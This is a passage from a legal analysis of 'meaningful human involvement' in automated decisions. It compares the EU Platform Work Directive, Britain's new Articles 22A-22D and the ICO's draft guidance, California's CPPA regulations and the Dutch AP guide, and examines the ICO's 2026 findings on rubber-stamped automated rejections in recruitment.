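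The directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. An employee who confirms 500 suspensions in an hour might satisfy a literal reading of Article 10(5). But according to the 2018 guidelines, those suspensions would still be solely automated under the GDPR. The same data protection authorities enforce both laws, so they will probably interpret them consistently. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt by extending the directive's requirements for people who oversee the software to the people who take these decisions.

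### Protection for those who overrule the software

Article 10(2) requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated systems effectively and to evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. The staffing requirement goes beyond the 2018 guidelines. It affects how much time overseers have for each decision, because a team of two cannot examine thousands of decisions properly.

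The directive also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. Article 22 has no such protection, although an employee has little real authority if she expects to be punished for using it. Suppose one employee clears thirty of every hundred drivers whom the software suspects of fraud, while her colleagues clear two. She may be the only one who reads the files, but a manager who sees only the numbers may conclude that she is slow and too lenient, and not renew her contract.

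An overseer dismissed for overruling the software too often would still have difficulty proving why she lost her job. If a platform worker shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive, Article 23 generally requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who work through the platform, such as drivers, but does not mention overseers, so she must rely on national law. A platform could also discourage overrides without punishing anyone, for example by requiring a written justification for each override but only one click to confirm the software's decision.

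At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers and equal treatment, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent it from happening again, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. This kind of supervision could work for fares because it covers many decisions together. However, a company may change its software every week, so two years is a long time between evaluations.

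### Reasons, review and compensation

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system has taken "or supported". This wording removes much of the incentive to employ nominal reviewers, because workers have the same right to an explanation whether or not a reviewer was involved. In 2023, a court in Amsterdam rejected a driver's claim to an explanation because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, but he could have demanded one under Article 11.

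The worker must be able to discuss the decision with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must also state its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. A message that only mentions fraud, like those Uber sent to three of the four drivers in the 2023 case, would hardly be enough.

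If the worker is not satisfied, he can request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. When a decision has infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it. Because the first period starts with the request and the second with the decision, the correction can be due before the reply. A driver suspended on 1 March who requests a review on 10 March may have to wait until 24 March for an answer, although the platform should have corrected any violation by 15 March.

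Where correction is impossible, the platform must offer adequate compensation. The better reading is that this covers working days lost to a wrongful suspension, because nobody can correct a lost day afterwards, although a platform might argue that restoring the account corrected the suspension. Article 18 supports compensation for lost days, since it separately requires member states to ensure compensation for damage from violations of the directive.

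Article 11 does not apply to workers who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness for companies that sell through online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. Many genuinely self-employed people could count as business users. They would lose the two-week review but keep the right to have a human decide on suspensions. Uber's drivers may not be among them, because the regulation covers only online intermediaries and the Court of Justice held in 2017 that an Uber service in Spain was a transport service and not merely an online intermediary.

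Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the same maximum as under the GDPR. Courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Under this rule, the drivers in the 2021 deactivation case could have asked for an order to disclose the Krakow employees' notes and the time they spent on each file.

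### Four states met the deadline

A directive generally has to become national law before people can rely on it against a company. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt national laws implementing the platform work directive. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania.

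Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have implemented some provisions, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had said in advance that it would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states, had called on the German government to present one before the deadline.

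The delay affects most of the drivers discussed so far, since neither France nor the Netherlands was among the four. National courts must interpret existing law in line with an overdue directive as far as they can, but they can't normally impose its duties on a private company. A driver in Tallinn whom an app automatically suspends can invoke the rule that a human must decide, while a driver in Paris still has to rely on Article 22 and may have to argue that a short suspension affected him significantly. The directive doesn't cover the British drivers who brought most of the Amsterdam cases, because Britain has left the EU.

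On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged member states to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can also take late states to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. That directive's deadline passed in December 2021, so the threat of a fine may not speed up implementation of the new rules much.

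## Written tests of meaningful involvement in Britain, California and the Netherlands

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions but does not define when a human has really decided, and Article 22 of the GDPR is unclear in much the same way. Courts have been settling the question case by case. Britain and California have instead written a test into their rules, and the Dutch AP published a guide in July 2025 for organisations that design human review. Under all three, clicking "confirm" without reading anything does not count as meaningful involvement. They differ on whether a reviewer who reads the file but doesn't understand the software qualifies, and on what the organisation must do if its reviewer does not.

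### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

When Britain left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law, the UK GDPR, with an Article 22 that closely followed the European one. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

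Under Article 22A, as printed in the official *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The 2018 guidelines had reached the same result by interpretation, but a British court can now apply it as statute. The Act does not define "meaningful". According to the version of the UK GDPR published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it adds only that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

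That sentence leaves open how profiling should affect the answer. The British regulator, the ICO, explains that profiles are often so complex that reviewers cannot fully explain or challenge the result. On this view, the more an outcome depends on a profile, the more the reviewer has to do. An officer can check a stated income against a payslip without using statistics, but she cannot use the file to check whether a predicted probability of default is right. The ICO's approach comes close to the "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA case, although profiling is only one consideration here. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

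The bigger change is that a British organisation, such as a bank, can now make most solely automated decisions without needing one of the three exceptions that an EU organisation must rely on. The government called this a "more permissive framework" (quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*), and the ICO called it "a right of challenge with safeguards" (reported by the legal blog Inside Privacy).

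An organisation that bases a decision even partly on sensitive data, such as health records, still needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authorisation. Organisations also may not rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose approved in advance for which they don't have to weigh the effects on the person.

Whenever the organisation makes a significant decision solely by automated means, Article 22C requires it to tell the person about the decision, let her respond, give her access to human intervention and let her contest the outcome. Slaughter and May, another law firm, points out that the ICO expects information about the actual decision, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. A refused borrower might learn, for instance, that three missed card payments counted most heavily against her.

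Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement and which effects count as significant. The minister can also add to the safeguards. A minister could strengthen the test by declaring that a reviewer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, or weaken it by declaring that any trained employee's signature is enough, which would put many nominal reviews beyond challenge. Critics of the bill objected to letting a minister redefine its central concepts. Parliament must approve such regulations but cannot normally amend them.

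### The ICO's draft guidance

British organisations have to look to a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), for the meaning of "meaningful". It was published on 31 March, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The March draft still appears to be the latest version, since the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is due to follow.

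In the draft, the ICO expects the person involved to:

- assess the decision at a point where this can have an actual impact on the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

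The training requirement is much more specific than the "competence" in the 2018 guidelines. An underwriter with twenty years of experience could fail to meet it if nobody had told her that the model tends to underrate self-employed applicants with irregular incomes.

The ICO also wants the reviewer to apply these criteria every time. If an officer spot-checks one refusal in ten, the other nine are solely automated. The reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the software doesn't count, because the designer never considers an individual case. Typing in an applicant's data doesn't count either. The organisation should keep a record of how the human was involved. Uber might have fared better in the Amsterdam appeal if it had kept such records.

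Binns and Veale had pointed out that the same type of decision may seriously affect one person and hardly affect another. The draft's answer is that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it is confident that it can accurately tell these people apart.

Its treatment of the word "decision" is less satisfactory. According to the ICO, a system that applies a simple rule set by a human is not making a decision of its own, as when a shop's website rejects a type of payment card that the shop doesn't accept. This is sensible for payment cards, but a lender could similarly argue that its managers decided in advance to refuse everyone with an income below £15,000, and that its software only applies their rule. An applicant might then have none of the safeguards, even though no one had considered her individually. The lender would find this harder to argue if the rule were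 based on a credit score, since calculating the score involves evaluating personal information.

### California's three conditions

California has a shorter test. It appears in regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued under the state's consumer privacy act. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

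- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision";
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The agency's board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

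A business that fails the test may still automate its decisions. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it must notify people in advance, give them information about the decision on request, and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The opt-out has exceptions, such as for some hiring tools that work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations exempt smaller companies unless personal data is central to their business.

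A reviewer who hears an appeal needs nearly the same abilities as one who decides beforehand. According to Lowenstein Sandler's (2025) summary of the rule, the reviewer must analyse the output, know how to interpret and use it, and have authority to change the decision. A Californian business can therefore have a qualified person review either every case or only the appeals. If that person reviews every case, this part of the regulations does not apply to the business's decisions.

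The agency's earlier draft, from November 2024, was much broader. It also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor. Under that wording, the rules would still have applied even if most of the bank officers in the SCHUFA case had read every file. Businesses protested, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and should limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement. Another objection in the comments published by the CPPA was that technology has informed human decisions for decades, for example when someone consults a medical diagnostic.

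In May 2025 the agency gave way and narrowed the definition. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA said it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, make the rules simpler for businesses and align them with those of other jurisdictions. The law firm Manatt also thought the change brought California closer to the European and British GDPR. The new definition is closer to the wording of Article 22, but the agency gave up the part of its draft that most resembled the SCHUFA test. In its *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency rejected an objection from some businesses that the definition was still too broad.

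California has since gone further for employees. A separate statute, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that an employer relying primarily on such a system must have a human "corroborate" the output. *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) adds that the reviewer must use information from outside the system, and that the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Requiring outside information is useful because a manager who only rereads the figures behind an alert will usually agree with it. She learns more if she asks the employee what happened.

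### The Dutch guide

The AP wrote its guide for the people who set up human review and the people who carry it out. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and the final version in July. The draft states that it is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive.

The guide has four factors, of which "people" comes first. In the draft, the AP suggests that organisations ask, among other things:

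- whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, or can obtain it;
- on what basis reviewers may depart from the algorithm, and how;
- whether they can disregard, correct or add to its data;
- whether they know what the organisation expects of them.

The AP's examples show why the additional information matters. Software may flag an unusually high amount as possible fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person's address is confidential for her protection. In another example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer notices that he had a dentist appointment that day.

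In a similar example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say whether the manager asked why the employee was late. That would be an obvious question under the AP's approach, because the clock records only when the employee arrived.

The AP also recognises that reviewers can come under pressure. In one example, a recruiter concludes from an interview that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, then sees that software has given the candidate's cover letter a 9. She may start to doubt her own judgement because the number looks more precise than her impression. In another, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, so they know what their employer wants even if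 they have full formal authority.

The factor "technology and design" covers automation bias and its opposite, an unreasonable distrust of algorithms, as well as the amount and order of the data on the screen and the danger of routine. A bank, for example, could show the officer the payslips before the score so that she forms her own view first. The AP covers timing, workload, authority and support under "process". "Governance" includes training, testing and monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the things organisations should monitor under the final guide.

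That summary overstates the legal force of the four factors by describing them as requirements. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP presents the guide as practical help. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, likewise states that its checklist (EDPS, 2026) is not a formal tool for assessing compliance.

Respondents to the Dutch consultation noticed this weakness. According to the AP's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), several asked what legal status the document had. Several also asked what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly. The final guide leaves both of these questions open, but the AP said it would work on what "significantly" means.

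Some respondents thought meaningful intervention was impossible if nobody could explain the algorithm or its data in understandable terms. This goes too far for facts that an official can check, such as a misplaced comma in an invoice, which she can confirm without knowing how the software found it. The objection is much stronger for predictions, because a reviewer who can neither check the result nor follow the reasoning has little to assess.

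Others feared that organisations would shift responsibility for the whole process onto individual reviewers, although errors often result from wider choices. The reviewers' presence could then make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Respondents also warned of "policy washing", in which an organisation builds a political choice into technology and nobody later takes responsibility for it. A reviewer can correct a mistake in one benefit claim but usually can't change a rule that sends all single parents' claims to the fraud team. One respondent, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), wrote that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", but holding reviewers accountable is fair only if the other three conditions are met.

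### One loan officer under three tests

Suppose an online bank's software scores loan applications and recommends refusing those below 60 points, which then go to an officer called Nora. Her screen shows the score in red, followed by the application and payslips. She can approve any loan without asking a manager. She learned in a half-day course what the scores mean, for example that about one in five borrowers with 55 points failed to repay. Nobody has told her which data the model uses or when it tends to be wrong. She handles eighty files in an eight-hour day, or one every six minutes. She reads the documents and approves about one application in a hundred.

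California's privacy act exempts much of the data that banks collect under federal financial law, so the comparison holds only if the regulations apply to her bank.

| | California | Britain (ICO draft) | Netherlands (AP guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can approve any loan herself | Meets a condition | Meets a criterion | Counts in her favour |
| She can interpret the score but doesn't know the model's weaknesses | Probably enough | Probably not enough | A gap in competence and training |
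| She has six minutes per file | No condition on time | No separate criterion, but she must consider the relevant data | Workload is a point to examine |
| She follows the recommendation 99 times in 100 | Irrelevant if she analyses each file | Raises doubts about her actual impact | A figure to monitor |
| What the bank must do if her involvement falls short | Give notice and information, and offer an opt-out or appeal | Provide the Article 22C safeguards | Rely on consent, a contract or a statute, or stop |

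Nora would probably pass California's test but fail the one in the ICO's draft. The AP's guide gives no definite answer, but an inspector could use it to raise many questions about her involvement. The Dutch bank therefore has the least certainty about its legal position, and it also faces the most serious consequences. If the AP found Nora's involvement nominal and no exception applied, all her refusals would be unlawful, whereas a British bank in the same position would only have to add safeguards.

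The tests differ mainly on what Nora has to know. California's condition is easier to prove, since the bank can produce the course material and show that she can read a score. However, a person who can read a score cannot necessarily tell when to distrust it. Suppose the model treats irregular income as a sign of risk, and an applicant who works as a theatre technician earns well, but mostly between September and May. If Nora knows about this weakness in the model, she will add up a full year's payslips. Otherwise she may see two low months in summer, conclude that they confirm the score, and sincerely believe that she has analysed the file. The ICO's criterion is better here because it concerns the errors a reviewer is supposed to catch.

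California's requirement to analyse other relevant information could lead to the same result if a court read it broadly enough to include the model's known weaknesses, which are arguably relevant to changing a decision. But "information" more naturally means information about the applicant, and businesses will certainly prefer that reading.

Nora's low approval rate proves little by itself, but it could matter a great deal in the EU if the score came from an outside agency such as SCHUFA. Her bank's reliance on the score could then put the agency in breach of Article 22 unless an exception applied, even if Nora satisfied every point in the AP's guide.

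### Whether a looser rule makes nominal reviewers unnecessary

Supporters of a more permissive rule can argue that the ban itself encourages organisations to use nominal reviewers. An organisation that is not allowed to automate a decision openly has a strong reason to automate it in practice and hire someone to sign it off. If it were allowed to automate openly, it could tell people that the decision was automated and use its staff for cases in which someone objects.

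A British bank gains less than an EU bank from pretending that people make its decisions. An EU bank with 1,000 applications a day and no exception to rely on saves some 330 hours of work a day if its staff spend ten seconds on each application instead of twenty minutes. A British bank can lawfully let its software decide and review only the refusals that applicants contest. If it refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants and a tenth of those contest the decision, forty reviews of twenty minutes take a little over thirteen hours. Giving all 1,000 applications a ten-second review instead would save only about ten hours, and the bank would have to lie about its process.

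The incentive to use nominal reviewers remains, since ten hours a day is more than one full-time job and a bank that uses them also avoids explaining its refusals. The incentive is still strong for sensitive data, where the British ban largely survives. An insurer that uses medical records and cannot meet any of the conditions has as much reason as before to have someone sign its decisions without properly reviewing them.

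The objection is that the looser rule leaves people worse off if their bank had been complying with the ban. Suppose that twenty of the 400 refusals are mistakes and that a careful officer would find all of them. The bank corrects all twenty if it genuinely reviews every application, and none if its review is nominal. Under the looser rule, it corrects two if the people wrongly refused contest as often as everyone else. The looser rule then produces more corrections overall only if more than nine in ten banks had nominal reviewers. If three in ten of the wrongly refused applicants contest, that threshold falls to seven in ten.

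This calculation is too favourable to the ban in one respect, because even careful officers miss mistakes. It also assumes that every bank would stop reviewing applications in advance as soon as the law allowed, when some would keep their officers to avoid losing good customers through bad refusals. But it shows that the case for loosening depends heavily on how common nominal review is. Its frequency among lenders is unknown, but the ICO published findings on recruiters in March 2026.

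People who contest decisions are also unlikely to be a random sample of those affected. An applicant with time, good English and some confidence in dealing with banks is more likely to complain than one who has been refused many times and expects another refusal. Review before the decision protects both equally, at least if the officer reviews each case properly.

Another way to weaken the incentive is to impose similar duties whether or not a human takes part. Colorado does this in a law that applies from 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law covers technology that helps to make, guide or assist an important decision about a person, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In Colorado, Nora's bank would gain nothing from a nominal reviewer, because after a refusal it would have to describe the software's role to the applicant either way. The Platform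 Work Directive similarly entitles workers to an explanation of decisions that a system has taken "or supported".

This approach seems better than loosening the ban, because it reduces the incentive to pretend that humans are meaningfully involved while keeping review in advance. Its disadvantage, which CalChamber and other businesses complained about in California, is that it covers many decisions that people really do make, with software only helping. Colorado exempts incidental and clerical uses, which should cover spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but there will be disputes about nearly everything between those tools and software that makes the decision itself.

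### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would change Article 22 in the same direction as British law, but by less. It would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when organisations may take them. The three existing exceptions would become the permitted grounds, and the safeguards would stay.

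The important change is that the contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today, a bank whose officers could read every application has difficulty showing that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, it would only have to show that it needs to decide on creditworthiness before it lends, which is easy. It could then let the software refuse applicants, and Nora would handle the complaints.

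Under the Commission's proposal, lenders would have much less reason to add nominal reviewers, and so probably would employers, who also decide on applicants with a view to a contract. The proposal would change less for an organisation that is not considering a contract with the person, such as a public office whose statute does not authorise automated decisions. Such an office would still have a reason to add a reviewer, and the proposal contains no definition of meaningful human involvement that would prevent the reviewer from being nominal. In that respect it is weaker than the British Act, which at least includes the word "meaningful".

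The proposal may not survive in this form. EDRi found that the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop the change, though the Commission's wording could return in the upcoming talks with the European Parliament. For now, the present Article 22 applies.

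## What the British regulator found among recruiters

The case for letting organisations automate openly is stronger if much of their human review is nominal anyway. The ICO has gathered some evidence on this from British employers. In *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, it concluded that many employers with automated hiring tools probably make solely automated decisions about candidates. But most of the employers it contacted thought their software only supported hiring managers, who made the decisions themselves.

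### Thirty-seven employers

During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use such tools, according to its *Introduction* to the report. The ICO found them through web searches and through case studies on the websites of more than ten tool providers. It then looked for signs of automated decisions in their privacy notices and careers pages, and chose employers to cover a range of sectors, providers and recruitment stages. It held 16 discussions by video and 21 by email. Some employers demonstrated their tools, and the ICO received privacy notices, impact assessments and records of how employers used personal data.

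Employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It did not examine what happened to individual candidates, so it depended heavily on what employers chose to show it. The report names no employers and gives no figures for how long managers spent on an application.

The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers were likely to be making solely automated decisions. It wrote to them with its reasons and recommendations, and all 16 agreed to act. The report's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement* and the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) both describe the finding more broadly than this count supports, without separating the 16 from the rest.

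The 16 employers make up 43 per cent of the 37. The ICO deliberately picked likely users, so this figure is not an estimate for British employers in general. It also includes employers that rejected candidates automatically and told them so. Even with these included, it is well below the threshold in the loan example, where loosening the ban corrected more mistakes once at least seven in ten banks had nominal review. But a few large recruiters with nominal review can affect more people than dozens of small ones.

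The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely. Some of them may have meant simple filters that the ICO does not regard as automated decisions, such as rejecting people who have no right to work in Britain.

### What the tools do

Employers mostly used the tools early on, before anyone had spoken to the candidate. They used them for jobs that attract many applicants, and for graduates and other beginners whose CVs reveal little. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that:

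- score and rank CVs and written applications;
- assess skills through computer games or psychometric tests;
- score written interview answers or transcripts of spoken ones;
- predict a candidate's personality from the language, tone and content of a video interview.

The ICO saw no employer using biometric data, for example to detect emotions in a video. Employers told it that the tools made hiring faster, brought better-performing candidates to the final stages and improved retention. Use of the tools will probably grow. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 70 per cent of employers expected to use more AI and automation in hiring over the next five years.

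Many tools produce a "fit score". The recruiter decides how much weight to give traits such as being adaptable or resourceful, and the software calculates how well each candidate matches. A hiring manager then reviews the scores on a dashboard and selects people for the next stage by hand. Employers argued that this made the manager the decision-maker.

The ICO was not convinced, because employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In 2024, after auditing developers, it had already warned that employers could use scores to make decisions even though many providers had not designed or marketed them for that purpose.

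### Red, amber and green

The ICO illustrates the problem with a manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. She can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates' rejections are solely automated because she rubber-stamped them.

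Suppose 500 people apply, and the software marks 100 green, 150 amber and 250 red. The manager spends ten minutes on each green application, which takes her almost 17 hours. She also opens 50 of the amber applications. She spends three seconds on each red one and finishes them all in under 13 minutes. She has then decided on the 150 green and amber candidates she reviewed, while the software has decided on the 250 red ones. By the same reasoning, the software also decided on the 100 amber candidates whose applications she never opened, though the ICO does not discuss such cases.

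This manager meets nearly all the requirements for a reviewer in the 2018 guidelines. She may overrule the software, she can see the relevant data, and she does real work on the green applications. But she does not use her powers for the red candidates. Binns and Veale's selective automation normally results from how an organisation sets up its process, but here it results from one employee's habits, and her employer may not know about it.

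The manager's training in the ICO's example does not help the employer either, because her instructions are adequate but she ignores them. That is unsurprising if she has only a week to deal with 500 applications. By contrast, Austria's Federal Administrative Court relied a good deal on instructions telling advisers to think for themselves when it approved the employment service's scoring system in 2025.

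Recruiters who use no software may also skim applications. A manager who spends three seconds on each of 500 paper CVs arguably treats most applicants no better, yet Article 22A does not apply to her. She does at least see something about each person, perhaps a job title or a university, while a manager who glances at a red mark sees only the software's conclusion. This difference is smaller if the manager in the ICO's example also glances at the candidate's answers, and the ICO does not specify how long she would have to look.

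### Judging each candidate separately

The ICO says an employer must ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate at every stage. If it does so only for candidates with high scores, the others are still subject to solely automated decisions. This follows fairly naturally from Article 22A, which defines automation in terms of a decision about a person, not a recruitment process as a whole. The ICO also considers this fairer, because human involvement can itself be a safeguard and candidates with low scores usually need it most.

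In its chapter of use cases, *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the ICO follows a fit score through three stages:

1. The software emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark. This is solely automated.
2. It ranks the rest, and managers interview those at the top. A manager rejects the others by hand without considering every application. This is solely automated too.
3. Managers meet the remaining candidates and choose among them on the basis of the interviews. These decisions are not solely automated.

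The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places. If such a company used software to reject 6,000 people by pass mark and rank the other 4,000, then interviewed the top 300, software alone would have turned away 9,700 applicants, yet the company could still truthfully say that a manager had interviewed everyone it hired.

If a manager accepts the software's ranking of 4,000 candidates and takes the top 300, the candidate in place 301 is rejected because of a calculation that nobody examined. An employer might argue that ranking is a comparison, so by picking the best 300 she has in a sense decided about all 4,000, but this would be a good argument only if she had compared them herself.

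### Review that does count

The ICO contrasts the traffic-light case with one in which a recruiter uses a similar tool to analyse candidates' answers to interview questions and rank the candidates by suitability. The recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the answers, and weighs up the tool's recommendations. She can also consult other material, such as CVs, before deciding whether each candidate progresses. The ICO accepts this process as meaningful human involvement.

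The example leaves out how many candidates there are and how often the recruiter departs from the ranking. The ICO's conditions for recruiters partly address the second omission. Recruiters must have authority and training, and they must not attach "disproportionate weight" to the tool's recommendations. A recruiter who read every answer but always followed the ranking might therefore fail to meet the conditions. Like the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, the ICO does not explain how to tell when a score has too much weight.

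Employers can help check whether human review is meaningful by measuring what happens to candidates with poor scores. In its chapter on *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, the ICO describes an employer whose traffic-light scores were not binding, so a green candidate might not get an interview and a red one might. But there was no evidence that this employer periodically checked the tool's results, and it did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores. It therefore could not show that reviewers used their discretion. A low figure would not prove rubber-stamping, since the red candidates might have been unsuitable, but without any figure the employer can't begin to investigate. Experiments address the separate question of whether recruiters who do read everything notice that a recommendation is biased.

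### Choosing the weights is not reviewing the candidate

Hiring managers and psychologists often help to configure the tools by choosing the traits that matter for a job and setting the pass mark. The ICO does not accept that the score therefore already contains human judgement, because this work ends long before the tool assesses anybody and the people who did it cannot alter a particular result.

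Suppose a manager gives "resourcefulness" a high weight, and the software measures it by how quickly people solve puzzles in a game. A candidate with a poor internet connection gets a low score. The manager's weighting was reasonable, but she could not have known about the connection when she set it, and no one who might have found out saw the score.

The ICO treats yes-or-no screening questions, which employers call "kill questions", differently, although humans also set these in advance. They ask, for instance, whether the applicant may work in Britain or holds a required qualification, and the software rejects everyone who answers no. In the ICO's view, the software is applying a fixed rule rather than making a decision, as when a shop website refuses certain payment cards.

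This causes few problems for questions about the right to work, but it is less convincing for questions about qualifications and skills. A nurse who trained abroad may answer no because she is unsure whether her certificate is equivalent. She is then rejected, and the employer owes her none of the safeguards for automated decisions. EU authorities might well disagree with the ICO, since the 2018 guidelines treat a speeding fine that follows automatically from a camera image as an automated decision, even though a speed limit is also a fixed rule.

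### Reviewing everyone or admitting automation

The ICO lets employers either change their process so that someone is meaningfully involved in every decision about every candidate, or accept that their decisions are solely automated and apply the safeguards in Article 22C.

DLA Piper calls human review of every candidate a high bar, particularly for employers with large volumes of applications, and expects many of them to accept automation instead. Reviewing 10,000 applications at five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of one person's full-time work. If the employer lets the software reject 9,700 people and 2 per cent of them ask for a human review, those reviews take about 65 hours at twenty minutes each. Employers buy these tools to save labour, and the ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when they were rejecting people.

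Employers that choose automation have a good deal of work to do before the safeguards function in practice. The chapter on *Transparency and safeguards* contains several examples of employers that fell short:

- One stated in its privacy policy that screening "may be automated", but did not explain which tools it used or how they affected decisions.
- One offered an online form for requesting human review, but never pointed candidates to the policy that contained the link.
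- One used a chatbot for first interviews and told candidates by email that they could ask for human intervention. It had no procedure for dealing with such requests.

Many employers lacked safeguards because they believed that a manager was making the decisions. In its summary, the ICO says that many instead had standard procedures for contesting decisions and obtaining human intervention, but in the detailed chapter it reports only limited examples, including two employers that offered human review as a general way to settle disputes.

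Almost all employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely questioned a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Presumably it is partly because many candidates did not know that software had rejected them, or that they could object. If candidates still rarely object once employers explain their rights, the safeguards on automated decisions will cost employers little and correct few mistakes.

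Timing is another weakness. The ICO expects candidates to be able to contest decisions "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. An employer that reviews a rejection after filling the post can offer the candidate little, whereas a bank can still grant a loan a month late. An employer that took the safeguards seriously would keep some interview places free until it had dealt with the first requests for review.

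DLA Piper also criticises the guidance for giving little practical detail on how to handle requests, and observes that people often use AI to write them. If candidates can write an objection in seconds, as they already can with applications, far more than 2 per cent may object. If 20 per cent did, the company in the example would need almost 650 hours for reviews and would lose much of the advantage of automation.

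### How industry and unions responded

Reactions to the report differed on whether the ICO had encouraged automated hiring or warned against it. Enterprise Times, a trade publication, ran the headline *ICO Approves the Use of Automated Hiring*, while DLA Piper took the report as a strong signal that enforcement might follow. Both readings have some basis, because the ICO supports using the tools to make decisions but expects employers to admit that they are doing so.

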